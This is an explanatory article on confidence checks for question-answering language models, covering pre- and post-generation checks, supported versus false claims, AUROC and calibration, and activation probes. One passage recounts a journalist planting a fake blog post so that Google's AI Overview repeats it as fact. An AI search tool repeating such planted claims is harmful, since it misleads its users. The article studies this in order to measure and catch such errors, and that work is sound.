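# Checking an AI model's answer after it is written: what this catches that earlier checks miss, and the limits of self-rating

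## When an answer can be checked, and how a check is scored

A large language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, predicting each piece from what came before. Chatbots and search engines use these models to answer questions. A wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one, so the people who run these systems add checks. Each check produces a confidence signal, which is any number that estimates how likely an answer is to be right or how well the evidence supports it. Some checks run before the model writes anything, and others run on the finished answer.

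### Three points at which to check

Many question-answering systems use retrieval, which means they fetch passages from a document collection and give them to the model together with the question. *From Logs to Faults* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an imagined engineer, Alex, who builds such a system as a chatbot for the staff of a large company. An employee asks how many days of parental leave new employees get. One component may reword the question to improve the search. Another turns it into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the system finds the passages in company documents whose vectors are closest. A further component may re-rank these passages and pass on the best. The language model writes an answer only after these steps.

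A model's confidence can be estimated from the question alone, before it writes an answer. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) write this uncertainty as U(x), where x is the question, and contrast it with U(x, y), the uncertainty about a particular answer y. A check can use x alone to estimate the model's ability to answer such a question at all. The estimated ability should be low for a question about one company's leave policy, since the policy was probably not in the model's training data.

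The next chance to check comes after the passages are retrieved. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a question as having sufficient context if the passages contain enough information to construct a plausible answer. Judging this requires neither the correct answer nor the model's answer. The answer only has to be plausible, so a passage that gives the wrong number of leave days still counts as sufficient. Checks on the question, or on the question and the passages, are called pre-generation checks, where "generation" means the model's writing.

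A post-generation check examines the answer itself. It can compare the answer with the passages to produce a support rating. It can also measure answer uncertainty, using the probabilities the model gave its words or how much its repeated answers differ. A third option is to ask the same model for a self-rating, its own judgement of how likely its answer is to be right. In Alex's example, the chatbot replied that the documents did not contain the information. Alex suspected the search, but found in the logs that the model had received a passage stating the number of days and ignored it. A sufficiency check would have correctly approved those passages, so it would not have stopped the wrong answer.

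Both problems are common. Naveed and colleagues examined 1,500 runs of five open-source retrieval systems and found at least one faulty stage in 37% of them, though more than a third of those runs still ended in a correct answer. Of the 357 runs that ended in a wrong answer, 71% had a fault before the model began to write, while in the other 29% the earlier stages had worked correctly.

### Unsupported and false are different errors

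An unsupported claim is a statement in the answer that the passages do not back, whether or not it is true. A false claim is wrong about the world, even if the passages back it. People use "hallucination" for both, which causes a lot of confusion. In ordinary use, supported and unsupported claims both occur in true and false forms.

If the leave policy is up to date and Alex's chatbot repeats the number in it, the answer is supported and true.

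An answer can be supported by its source and still be false if the source is false. Thomas Germain, a technology journalist, published a post on his own website about a made-up hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota, in which he ranked himself first. A day later he searched Google for the best hot-dog-eating technology journalists. Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary above the search results, put him first and cited his victory, according to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint from The New York Times. Comparing that answer with its source would have found no error. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain explains that he was following up a tip that manipulating these tools could be as easy as publishing a blog post.

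Naveed and colleagues give an example of an answer that is true but unsupported. An employee asks what GDPR stands for. The search misses the section that defines the term (the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation), but the model answers correctly from its training data. Nobody notices the failed search until someone asks about a company procedure that isn't in that data.

In the last combination, the claim is both unsupported and false. Someone asked Google what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. The AI Overview said there was no record of his induction, but it linked to the organisation's website, which lists him as an inductee.

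The GDPR and Yo-Yo Ma answers both lack support, but the passages did not cover GDPR, whereas the website contradicted the answer about Ma. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) bases its two definitions on this difference. Under a support criterion, an answer fails if it contains any claim that the reference text does not back. Under a factual criterion, it fails only if a claim contradicts the reference or if a specific claim, such as a date or a name, is untrue. The paper's reference texts are the short correct answers supplied with a set of test questions, so a contradiction is good evidence that the claim is false. Contradicting a retrieved passage is weaker evidence because the passage may not be correct, as the hot-dog championship example shows.

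Treating every claim the reference doesn't support as a factual error can ruin a measurement. Valjakka and colleagues had people mark 900 answers from three small models for factual errors, then had seven language models grade the same answers, two of which had also written some of them. When instructed to flag anything the reference did not support, one grader, GPT-5.4, flagged 144 of the 147 Mistral-7B answers that the human marker had passed, mostly for details missing from a very short reference. When it was instructed to flag factual errors instead, its false alarms fell to 40, but it missed 17 errors, having missed none before. Another grader, Claude Opus 4.7, went only from 28 false alarms to 24, so the damage depends on how a grader interprets a loosely worded instruction.

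Refusals are hard to score under either criterion. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question-answering systems for companies, recognizes that a reply can be faithful to the evidence but still incorrect if it says that evidence is missing when the question has an answer. If Alex's search had failed to find the leave policy, "the documents do not contain this" would have accurately described what the model received, but it would not have helped the employee.

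*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) examines how often Google's AI Overviews are correct and how often their cited sources support them. Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, put questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with known answers, to Google. Of 1,609 AI Overviews, 39% answered correctly and cited sources that supported every claim. Another 52% answered correctly but contained at least one unsupported claim, and 9% were wrong. In the wrong answers, about half of the individual claims were supported. When Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, Oumi compared the two models on 158 questions. Correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, while answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%.

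The exact shares are uncertain. "Correct" covers only the answer to the question, so some of the unsupported extra claims may also be false. Oumi could not see what text Google's model had received, so some of the missing support may have been in text that Oumi did not read. Oumi used its own model to judge support, and the reported hand check of that model covered 25 accurate overviews. Google objects that the test questions contain errors and do not resemble what people search for. Even so, the gap between 91% correct and 39% both correct and supported looks real, and a single "reliability" figure would hide it.

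### Where the numbers come from

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). After "The museum opened in", it might give 0.7 to "1986", 0.2 to "1987" and the rest to everything else. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) explains that researchers often correct this product for length, because every added token makes it smaller. For an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the length-corrected version, here the cube root, is 0.71. *AB-RAG* (2026), which proposes a confidence score for retrieval systems, instead uses the plain average of the token probabilities, which here is 0.73. All three numbers measure how readily the model writes those particular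 words, not the probability that the answer is true.

If the program that runs the model always picks the most probable token, the same input should give the same answer each time. The program can also draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, so repeated runs may disagree. For example, if five runs produce "1986" four times and "1987" once, the share that agrees with the most common answer is 0.8. *AB-RAG* offers this share as a confidence signal that can be used instead of token probabilities.

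A model can also state its confidence in words. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that this stated confidence and the token probabilities are not interchangeable, because one may match the model's real accuracy while the other does not. In *BITEM at the NTCIR-19 R2C2 Task*, Knafou, Mottin and colleagues (2026) describe their question-answering system, in which a separate program, rather than the model, computes the confidence, mainly from how many different passages contain evidence that has passed a check.

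### Scoring a signal on five answers

Suppose a system has answered five questions and a person has marked the answers. Three are right, with confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Two are wrong, with confidence 0.85 and 0.5.

One way to score the signal is to measure how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one right and one wrong answer drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with ties counting as half a win. If three right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have 0.85 and 0.5, there are six possible pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in both pairs that include the 0.9 answer, and in one pair each for the 0.8 and 0.6 answers,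 so AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

Calibration measures how well confidence values match the share of answers that are right. If a signal is well calibrated, about 80% of all answers with confidence 0.8 are right. Mean confidence over the five answers is 0.73, but only 0.60 of them are right, so the system is overconfident by 0.13. To compute calibration error, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. For the five answers, the result is 0.13 with a single bin and 0.41 with a separate bin for each answer. The choice of bins matters less with larger samples, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that it still affects published values and that authors rarely justify it. The Brier score avoids bins by averaging the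 squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and the five answers score 0.24.

The remaining two measures apply when a system withholds the answers it is least sure of. Coverage is the share of questions it still answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct.

| Cutoff | Answers kept | Coverage | Right among those kept | Selective accuracy |
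|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 100% | 3 | 60% |
| 0.55 | 4 | 80% | 3 | 75% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 60% | 2 | 67% |
| 0.87 | 1 | 20% | 1 | 100% |

A stricter cutoff does not always improve accuracy. A cutoff at 0.7 keeps three answers, two of them right, which is more accurate than no cutoff but less accurate than a cutoff at 0.55. Raising the cutoff from 0.55 to 0.7 removes a right answer but keeps the wrong answer that has a confidence of 0.85.

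### Good ranking with bad calibration

If the three right answers instead get confidence 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, and the two wrong ones get 0.96 and 0.95, every right answer ranks above every wrong one, so AUROC is a perfect 1.0. But calibration is very poor, because mean confidence is 0.97 and accuracy is only 0.60. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes the opposite case, a hypothetical system that assigns 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to separate right answers from wrong ones.

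Real signals show the same split between ranking and calibration, though less starkly. Chen and colleagues tested two ways of averaging readings from inside Qwen-14B, a mid-sized open model, on trivia questions. The weighted average ranked answers better than the plain average, with an AUROC of 0.719 against 0.670, but its calibration error was much higher, at 0.265 against 0.035. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) compared more than ten methods on about 347,000 worked solutions from six models. One method had the best AUROC, 0.672, and a different one had the lowest calibration error, 0.148.

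An accurate system does not necessarily have a good confidence signal either. In a competition with 25 entries, Knafou and colleagues' system ranked sixth on accuracy, with 92% of its answers right, but thirteenth on a score that rewards high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones.

Which property matters depends on how someone uses the score. A company whose staff have time to reread a tenth of the answers needs only the ranking, because they will reread the lowest-scoring tenth whether those scores are near 0.2 or near 0.95. Ranking is also enough for withholding answers below a cutoff, provided that someone chose the cutoff by looking at marked answers from the same system. Ranking also suits signals that are not probabilities, which is why *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC to score agreement among repeated answers.

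Calibration is necessary when people read a score as the probability that an answer is correct. A patient may see "90%" beside a medical answer, or a company may release any answer scoring above 0.9 without review. The signal that ran from 0.95 to 0.99 ranked the answers perfectly, but the company would still release all five, including the two wrong ones. Comparing scores from two models also requires calibration, or at least a common scale.

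Researchers disagree about whether calibration or ranking matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want a calibration score beside every benchmark result and consider ranking less useful once a system is in service. Yona and colleagues advise anyone trying to eliminate errors to put ranking first, because calibration is averaged over all answers and can look excellent even when right and wrong answers get the same scores. Their case seems stronger for a check meant to stop bad answers. With enough marked answers, a developer can rescale a signal until its numbers match the accuracy, but stretching or squeezing the scale never changes the order of the answers.

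AUROC is noisy on small samples. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) reports 0.851 for GPT-5.5 on 200 cases, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 0.90, so a lead of two or three points in a test of that size means little. AUROC also doesn't show how many correct answers must be withheld to reach a given error rate. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers means discarding 52% of the correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they found in published work on factual questions, the loss is still about 28%, and it drops below 5% only when AUROC reaches 0.95.

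## Why the finished answer can reveal what the question cannot

A pre-generation check estimates the model's chance of answering a question correctly, while a post-generation check judges the answer the model gave. The difference is clearest when a model only sometimes answers the same question correctly.

### One question, a hundred answers

Suppose a model samples its tokens at random and answers a certain question correctly 60% of the time. The best possible score based on the question alone is then 0.6 for every answer, right or wrong.

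Now add a checker that reads each answer and approves 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it sorts them like this:

| Verdict | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 54 | 12 | 82% |
| Rejected | 6 | 28 | 18% |
| All | 60 | 40 | 60% |

Anyone who sees the checker's verdict can now estimate the chance that an answer is right at 82% or 18%, depending on the verdict, although the model is no more accurate. The question-based score gives 60% for every answer. For these 100 answers, the checker's AUROC is 0.80, while the question-based score's is 0.5 because it scores right and wrong answers the same.

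Adding the retrieved passages to a pre-generation check doesn't change this, as long as the model writes all 100 answers from the same passages. The passages may raise or lower the estimate, but equally for every answer. Alex's chatbot had the right passages, and only its reply showed that the model hadn't used them.

A score based only on the question can look excellent on a test that mixes easy and hard questions. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, with a signal that scores every answer to an easy question 0.95 and every answer to a hard one 0.05. The signal is perfectly calibrated, and if half the questions are easy, its AUROC over the whole test is 0.95. But it cannot separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

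Taubenfeld and colleagues tested how well a model's confidence separates right from wrong solutions to the same question. They drew 30 worked solutions per question from each of nine open models released in 2024, on mathematics and reasoning questions, and counted how often a right solution had higher confidence than a wrong one. This happened in 52.2% of comparisons when the model rated its own solution as 0 or 1, 56.1% when it used a scale from 0 to 100, and 59.0% when confidence was the length-corrected probability of the solution. The best method, at 62.3%, asked for a 0 or a 1 and used the probability that the model gave to "1". The plain 0-or-1 rating had the lowest calibration error of the four, 0.005 after rescaling, but was the worst at telling right from wrong.

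These shares reflect a clear benefit, but one far smaller than that of the checker in the table. A checker with an AUROC of 0.62 might approve 72% of right answers and 48% of wrong ones. That would move the 60% estimate to 69% after approval and 45% after rejection. Reading the answer can therefore improve the estimate, by an amount that depends on the checker.

### The same argument in bits

Information theory gives a general form of this argument. The uncertainty about a fair coin toss is one bit. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the uncertainty about whether it is right is 0.97 bits. The verdict of the checker in the table lowers this to 0.68 bits on average. The reduction of 0.29 bits is the mutual information between the verdict and correctness, written I(verdict; Y), where Y records whether the answer is right.

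With Q for the question, R for the retrieved passages and A for the answer, the claim is:

I(Q,R,A;Y) ≥ I(Q,R;Y) ≥ I(Q;Y)

The last term, I(Q;Y), is everything the question can reveal about whether the answer will be right, such as how difficult the subject is and whether the question asks for an obscure date. The middle term adds information from the passages. For example, if the search failed to find the leave policy, a correct answer is less likely, and the question alone might not have shown that. The first term adds information from the answer, which may contain a number that the passages contradict.

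Each step can only add information or leave it unchanged, since someone who receives an extra document can ignore it. The passages add I(R;Y|Q), the information they carry about correctness for someone who already knows the question. The answer adds I(A;Y|Q,R), the information it carries about correctness for someone who also knows the passages. Either gain can be zero. For example, if the model always copies the same sentence from a given set of passages, someone who has read them and knows the model does this learns nothing new from the answer.

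The inequality holds only if the late checker still has the question and the passages. The answer "1986" on its own may reveal less about correctness than the question did, because a checker who sees only the year can't tell what it refers to.

The three terms are also upper limits on the information a check can provide about Y. A real check turns what it reads into a verdict or a number, and by the data processing inequality, this processing cannot add information about Y that was not in the input. It can easily lose information, though. For example, a count of the letters in the answer comes after generation, but it may carry almost no information about correctness, and a decent estimate of the question's difficulty would be more informative.

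### A theorem that claims too much

*Anchored Confabulation* (Lathkar, 2026) makes the stronger claim that any post-generation signal is at least as informative as any pre-generation one. The letter-counting signal and a signal that always returns 0.5 are both counterexamples.

The full proof, in an appendix, establishes only that the best possible signal computed from the question and the answer is at least as informative as the best one computed from the question alone. Lathkar acknowledges there that this result is an upper bound and does not identify which signal reaches it. Two shorter versions of the proof are faulty. One starts from the premises that a signal cannot contain more information than the answer it comes from, and that the answer contains at least as much as the question. It does not follow that the signal contains at least as much as the question, just as Ann need not be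 as tall as Carl if neither is taller than Ben. The other, in the main text, assumes that the passages carry no information about the target once the question is known, but according to the appendix, the answer adds nothing under that condition.

The paper's experiments show how far a real late signal can fall below the ceiling. Lathkar put 1,800 questions from four public datasets to a system that fetched the five closest passages and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write an answer. A second system added facts from a knowledge graph, a network of statements such as "film, directed by, person" that a language model had extracted from the documents. The signals had to predict which questions the second system would answer better, measured by how many words its answer shared with a reference answer. The second system did better on 57.7% of the questions.

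This target differs from correctness because a correct first answer counts as worth replacing if the second system's wording is closer to the reference, and a wrong one counts as fine if the second system did just as badly. The results are therefore evidence about when to try a more resource-intensive search, and only indirect evidence about catching errors.

On that target, features of the question reached an AUROC of 0.537. The wording of the answer reached 0.478, slightly worse than guessing. Lathkar computed the wording score by hand-chosen weights from phrases such as "I believe", the share of names and numbers, signs of struggle such as "it's unclear", the length of the answer and how many of the question's names it mentioned. A rating of the passages reached 0.495. (One table labels this last figure as a blend of wording, agreement among repeated answers and the passage rating, so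 it isn't a clean measurement of the rating.)

The paper classes the passage rating as post-generation, but the rating prompt contains only the question and the passages. The model does not see the answer when it rates how well the passages support answering the question. The rating is therefore a sufficiency check run after generation, and its low score is weak evidence of what reading an answer can achieve.

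In one of Lathkar's examples, the question was in what year a certain person's university was founded. The first system replied "1876" when the correct year was 1904, and the wording score gave the reply a confidence of 0.91. The passages named the university but did not give a founding year, yet the passage rating was still fairly high at 0.78. Neither signal compared the answer with the passages. A check that did so would have looked for support for "1876" and should have found none.

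Lathkar also trained classifiers to combine the signals. The early features describe the question and the retrieved documents. The late features are the wording score and a combined score from repeated answers and the passage rating. Logistic regression adds up the features with fixed weights, so increasing a given feature either always raises the prediction or always lowers it. Gradient-boosted trees combine many small decision rules, so the same feature can raise the prediction in one range of its values and lower it in another.

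| Features | AUROC, logistic regression | AUROC, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.533 | 0.563 |
| Late | 0.524 | 0.678 |
| Both | 0.541 | 0.693 |

Whether late features outperform early ones can depend on the classifier. The late features are clearly better with boosted trees but slightly worse with logistic regression, even though both classifiers have exactly the same information.

The practical gain was smaller than the AUROCs suggest. When the classifier could send 32% of the questions to the second system, average word overlap with the reference was 0.300 using early features, 0.314 using late ones and 0.324 using both. Sending every question to the second system scored 0.472, higher than any of the paper's classifiers at any setting, so the benefit of choosing which questions to send was lower cost. The abstract also reports an AUROC of 0.759 for a classifier trained on only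 200 labelled questions, but an appendix gives 0.607 for that training size. The 0.759 comes from a single dataset in the test that used all 1,800 questions.

### When higher confidence goes with worse answers

The inequality is about how much information a signal carries, regardless of its direction. A signal with an AUROC of 0.3 is as informative as one with 0.7, because reversing its scores gives 0.7. But a company that doesn't know the scores are reversed will tend to release the bad answers and hold back the good ones.

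Lathkar claims to have found such a reversal on questions that need three linked facts, such as the film in which an actor first appeared, then its director, then the director's birthplace. On 160 of these questions from the MuSiQue dataset, confidence in the answer's wording predicted that the second system would do better. The AUROC was 0.582 for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, 0.702 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 0.731 for Claude Opus 4.6, the largest. The proposed explanation is that the passages cover the two ends of the chain but miss the middle, and the model fills the gap from memory in a confident tone. If so, better models would make these unsupported answers sound more convincing.

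The effect did not replicate on GPT-4o, where the AUROC on 77 questions was 0.527, statistically indistinguishable from guessing. It also did not replicate with Claude Sonnet on a new sample of 200 MuSiQue questions, where the AUROC was 0.531. Lathkar calls the second result a weak positive replication because the figure is still above 0.5, and blames very short reference answers for making the target noisy. That noise may partly explain the low score, but a signal with no effect would score above 0.5 about half the time, so being above 0.5 is weak evidence of replication.

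The 0.702 could also have a second explanation. The paper says the first system had correctly answered the questions on which the second system did no better. But on MuSiQue the first system's average word overlap with the reference was only 0.083, so many of those answers were probably wrong too. If the model hedged on questions that both systems got wrong, low confidence would be associated with "no benefit from switching", and the AUROC would rise above 0.5 even if confident answers were right more often than hesitant ones. Testing confidence against correctness would settle this.

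The paper's title refers to a further claim, that giving the model one correct intermediate fact makes the reversal stronger. When Lathkar added the facts to the prompt one at a time, the AUROC for Claude Sonnet went from 0.613 with none to 0.656 with one, 0.595 with two and 0.536 with all three. The initial rise is about the size of the sampling error for a single AUROC on 160 questions. It disappeared when Lathkar rescored the same answers with the fuller wording score, which gave 0.616 with no facts and 0.589 with one. The predicted peak after the first round was also absent in a related test where GPT-4o fetched new passages in several rounds. The decline once the model has every fact is better supported, since it recurred with both scores and with Claude Haiku.

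GPT-4o did show a reversal when Lathkar asked it to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. Those ratings reached 0.730 with no added facts and 0.684 with one, far above the scores from its wording. However, Lathkar kept the target labels from the earlier experiment, in which Claude Sonnet wrote the answers. GPT-4o was therefore more confident on questions where Claude Sonnet would have gained from the second system, but it may not have been more confident in its own mistakes.

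The evidence for a general reversal is weak, but the possibility is worth testing. Anyone who uses a late signal needs some graded answers from the same system and the same kind of question, at least to find out whether a high value suggests a right answer or a wrong one.

### What reading the answer adds for a checker with no limits

A deeper objection applies even to the correct version of the inequality. If the model always picks the most probable token, the question and the passages determine the answer. A checker with unlimited computing power and a copy of the model could work out the answer before the model wrote it. For that checker, I(A;Y|Q,R) is zero, so the finished answer adds no information.

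The objection also applies to the retrieval step. If a fixed search runs over a fixed document collection, the question also determines the passages, so all three terms of the inequality are equal for a checker that also has the collection. Lathkar's main answers came from this kind of set-up, where the theorem holds but does not guarantee a gain.

The objection does not apply when the model samples its answers randomly. In the example of the 100 answers, the model's random draws determined which ones were correct. Even an unlimited checker cannot work out those draws from the question or the passages, so it has to read the answer. But the table could equally describe 100 different questions that look equally hard to a pre-generation check, each answered once without randomness. A real checker would gain just as much from reading those answers, although an unlimited one would gain nothing.

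Computation can make information usable without adding any. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with encrypted messages. An encrypted message and its decrypted text carry the same information in the ordinary sense, because unlimited computing power can turn one into the other. But a reader who can't break the code can use only the decrypted text.

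Xu and colleagues turn this into a definition. They fix a family V of predictors that the observer is able to run, and let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average surprise about Y that any predictor in the family can reach after seeing X. Surprise here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened. The usable information is then

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

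where H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprise without seeing X. If V contains every possible predictor, this reduces to ordinary mutual information. If V is limited, the data processing inequality no longer holds, and processing X can raise the usable information.

In a question-answering system, the language model processes a question and its passages to produce an answer. Suppose someone asks for the two prime factors of 8,633 and the model answers "89 and 97". A checker who can multiply but cannot factor large numbers could say little about the question beforehand, but can now check the answer by multiplying 89 by 97. Similarly, it is easier to look for the date "1876" in five passages than to predict that the model would write it.

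Other researchers have found the same puzzle in the training of neural networks. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) points out that the language model BERT's numerical representation of a sentence contains exactly the same information about any task as the sentence itself, yet is much more useful to the programs that work from it. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games at a superhuman level from only the rules and games against itself. The rules and the learning procedure both have short descriptions, so on classical measures the trained program contains almost no new information. Finzi and colleagues conclude that a theory of information must consider what the observer can compute.

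Seeing the answer can't make an unlimited checker's judgment worse, because it can always ignore an answer that doesn't help. A limited checker, such as another language model, may be unable to ignore a fluent answer and may judge worse after reading it than it would have from the question and the passages alone. The definition of usable information allows this unless the family V includes predictors that ignore the answer.

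A checker can see what the model said by reading the answer, but needs another source to tell whether it is true, such as the passages, a calculation or the checker's own knowledge. A model that rates its own answer knows no more about the facts than it did when it wrote the answer, which is one reason it can approve its own mistakes.

### Paying for the answer first

The gain comes from computation, but if the system was going to answer the question anyway, only the check adds to the total. The added computation matters more when a check decides which of several models should answer. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, compare two ways of choosing. Routing picks a model from an estimate made before any model runs. Cascading runs a cheap model first, judges its answer and moves on to a more expensive model if the answer isn't good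 enough. They find that routing depends on accurate estimates before the answer is written, while cascading depends on accurate estimates afterwards. Without a good estimate at that later stage, cascading is of little use even when the models differ greatly in size. Their own method uses both kinds of estimate, can revise its choice after each answer, and outperformed routing and cascading on their tests.

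Using the checker from the first example to decide which questions go to a larger model gets more of them right than choosing at random. Suppose a small model costs 1 unit per question and is right 60% of the time, and a large one costs 5 units and is right 90% of the time, including on questions the small model got wrong. If the system runs the small model first and passes on the 34% of answers that the checker rejects, it gets about 85% of questions right at an average cost of 2.7 units, excluding the cost of the check. If the checker rejects 34% of answers at random, accuracy drops to 70% at the same cost. Sending a random 34% of questions straight to the large model also gives 70%, but costs only 2.36 units because the small model doesn't run on those questions first.

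## Checking the question and the retrieved passages first

A check that runs before the model answers can save the computation needed to write an answer, and it can send the system back for better passages. Someone building a chatbot like Alex's can check the question first, then the search scores of the results, and then the text of the passages.

### Asking the model whether it can answer

The simplest check is to ask the model whether it can answer the question accurately, and to have it reply only "Yes" or "No". The model doesn't have to write the reply, because a program can read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. The program rescales them to add up to 1, so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 give a confidence of 0.75. Chen and colleagues write this number as P(YES) in their work on query-level uncertainty.

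Their own method, Internal Confidence, is a weighted average of many such readings. A language model has a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The model normally computes the next token's probabilities from the last layer at the last token, but a program can compute P(YES) from any layer at any token. By the paper's formula, the last layer gets about 72% of the weight, the one before it 27% and all the others together about 1%. The weights fall off in the same way across tokens. The method needs no training and uses the same weights for every model.

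Chen and colleagues tested it on three open models, with 3.8, 8 and 14 billion parameters, using questions on trivia, science and school mathematics. The mean AUROC across the three subjects was 0.598 for the smallest model, 0.642 for the middle one and 0.671 for the largest. Using only the reading from the last token and last layer gave 0.598, 0.555 and 0.609, so averaging readings helped the two larger models but made no difference for the smallest.

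The main advantage of checking the question first is speed. On the mathematics questions, Internal Confidence took 0.3 seconds per question with the largest model, while eight checks on finished answers took between 10 and 181 seconds, including time spent writing the answer. In the paper's table, Internal Confidence's AUROC of 0.668 is higher than those of seven of these checks but lower than the 0.685 for the probability of the whole answer, which took 25 seconds. The paper's text nevertheless calls Internal Confidence's score the best of the group.

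The method needs the model's activations, which users can't access when a model is offered only over the internet. It also estimates only whether the model can answer from memory, so the score for the parental leave question should be low even if the search later finds the policy. A low score is therefore a good reason to search rather than refuse to answer.

### Training a probe on the question

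A developer who has graded answers from a model can train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, gave trivia questions to six open models, saved the activations at the last token of each question, and graded the answer that followed. They then averaged the activations that came before right answers, averaged those that came before wrong ones, and subtracted the second average from the first to get a direction, w. A new question with activations h gets the score

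score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If the averages are (4, 1) for right answers and (0, 1) for wrong ones, then w is (4, 0) and the midpoint is (2, 1). A question with activations (3, 5) scores 1, and a positive score puts it on the side of the right answers.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared the probe with a classifier that used only the question's text and with the confidence the model stated when asked. They trained the probe and the text classifier only on trivia. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

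| Test questions | Probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| School mathematics | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

The text classifier beat the probe on trivia for five of the six models, but much of what it learned did not transfer to other facts. The probe transferred well to birth years and cities but failed on mathematics. Training a probe on 160 graded questions was enough for robust results, although each model needs its own probe.

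One of the probe's most confident errors involved Mistral 7B, a small open model. When asked when A. A. Milne, the author of *Winnie-the-Pooh*, was born, the model answered 1892 instead of 1882. The probe's high score is reasonable for a question about such a well-known writer, and the wrong date appears only in the answer.

Probes have done better on programming. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 on 444 tasks, compared with 0.657 for predictions based on prompt length. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) found AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.90 for two small coding models, but a classifier that used only the words in the task reached 0.86 and 0.84. Much of a high score can therefore come from telling easy tasks from hard ones.

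Long reasoning seems to make the outcome harder to predict. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, on mathematics problems. When they raised its reasoning effort from low to high, accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The size of this drop is uncertain, because a more flexible probe's AUROC fell only from 0.79 to 0.76, and one of the three test sets in the average has only 30 problems, of which the model failed about two at high effort. But on a separate set of almost 3,000 competition problems, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the model's success rate also fell, from 0.58 to 0.40. A plausible reason is that more of the outcome now depends on steps the model takes after the probe's prediction is made.

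Even a mediocre probe can save a lot of money. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe for each of five models or effort settings, then sent each question to the option with the best predicted success after a penalty for cost. On the MATH benchmark, this routing matched the 92% accuracy of the strongest option at about 70% lower cost. On easier school problems, the router ended up using a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, which got 94.5% right for $0.34, compared with 94.4% for $2.40 using GPT-OSS-20B at high effort.

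### Deciding whether to search

A system can also use early signs of doubt to decide whether to search at all. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, by Moskvoretskii, Marina and colleagues, compares 35 methods for making this decision, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 500 questions from each of six datasets. Many of the methods have the model draft an answer from memory and search only if the draft looks doubtful, so the check comes after a draft is written but before the system retrieves anything.

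On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the model answered 44.6% correctly without searching and 49.6% when it always searched. With a gate that used the most uncertain token in the draft to decide whether to search, the model searched for 73% of the questions and answered 50.6% correctly. On the TriviaQA dataset, searching every time lowered accuracy from 63.6% to 61.0%, because irrelevant passages can mislead a model that already has the answer. With the same gate, the model searched for only 22% of those questions and answered 65.0% correctly. On questions that need several linked facts, the model with the gate searched almost every time, and its accuracy improved little.

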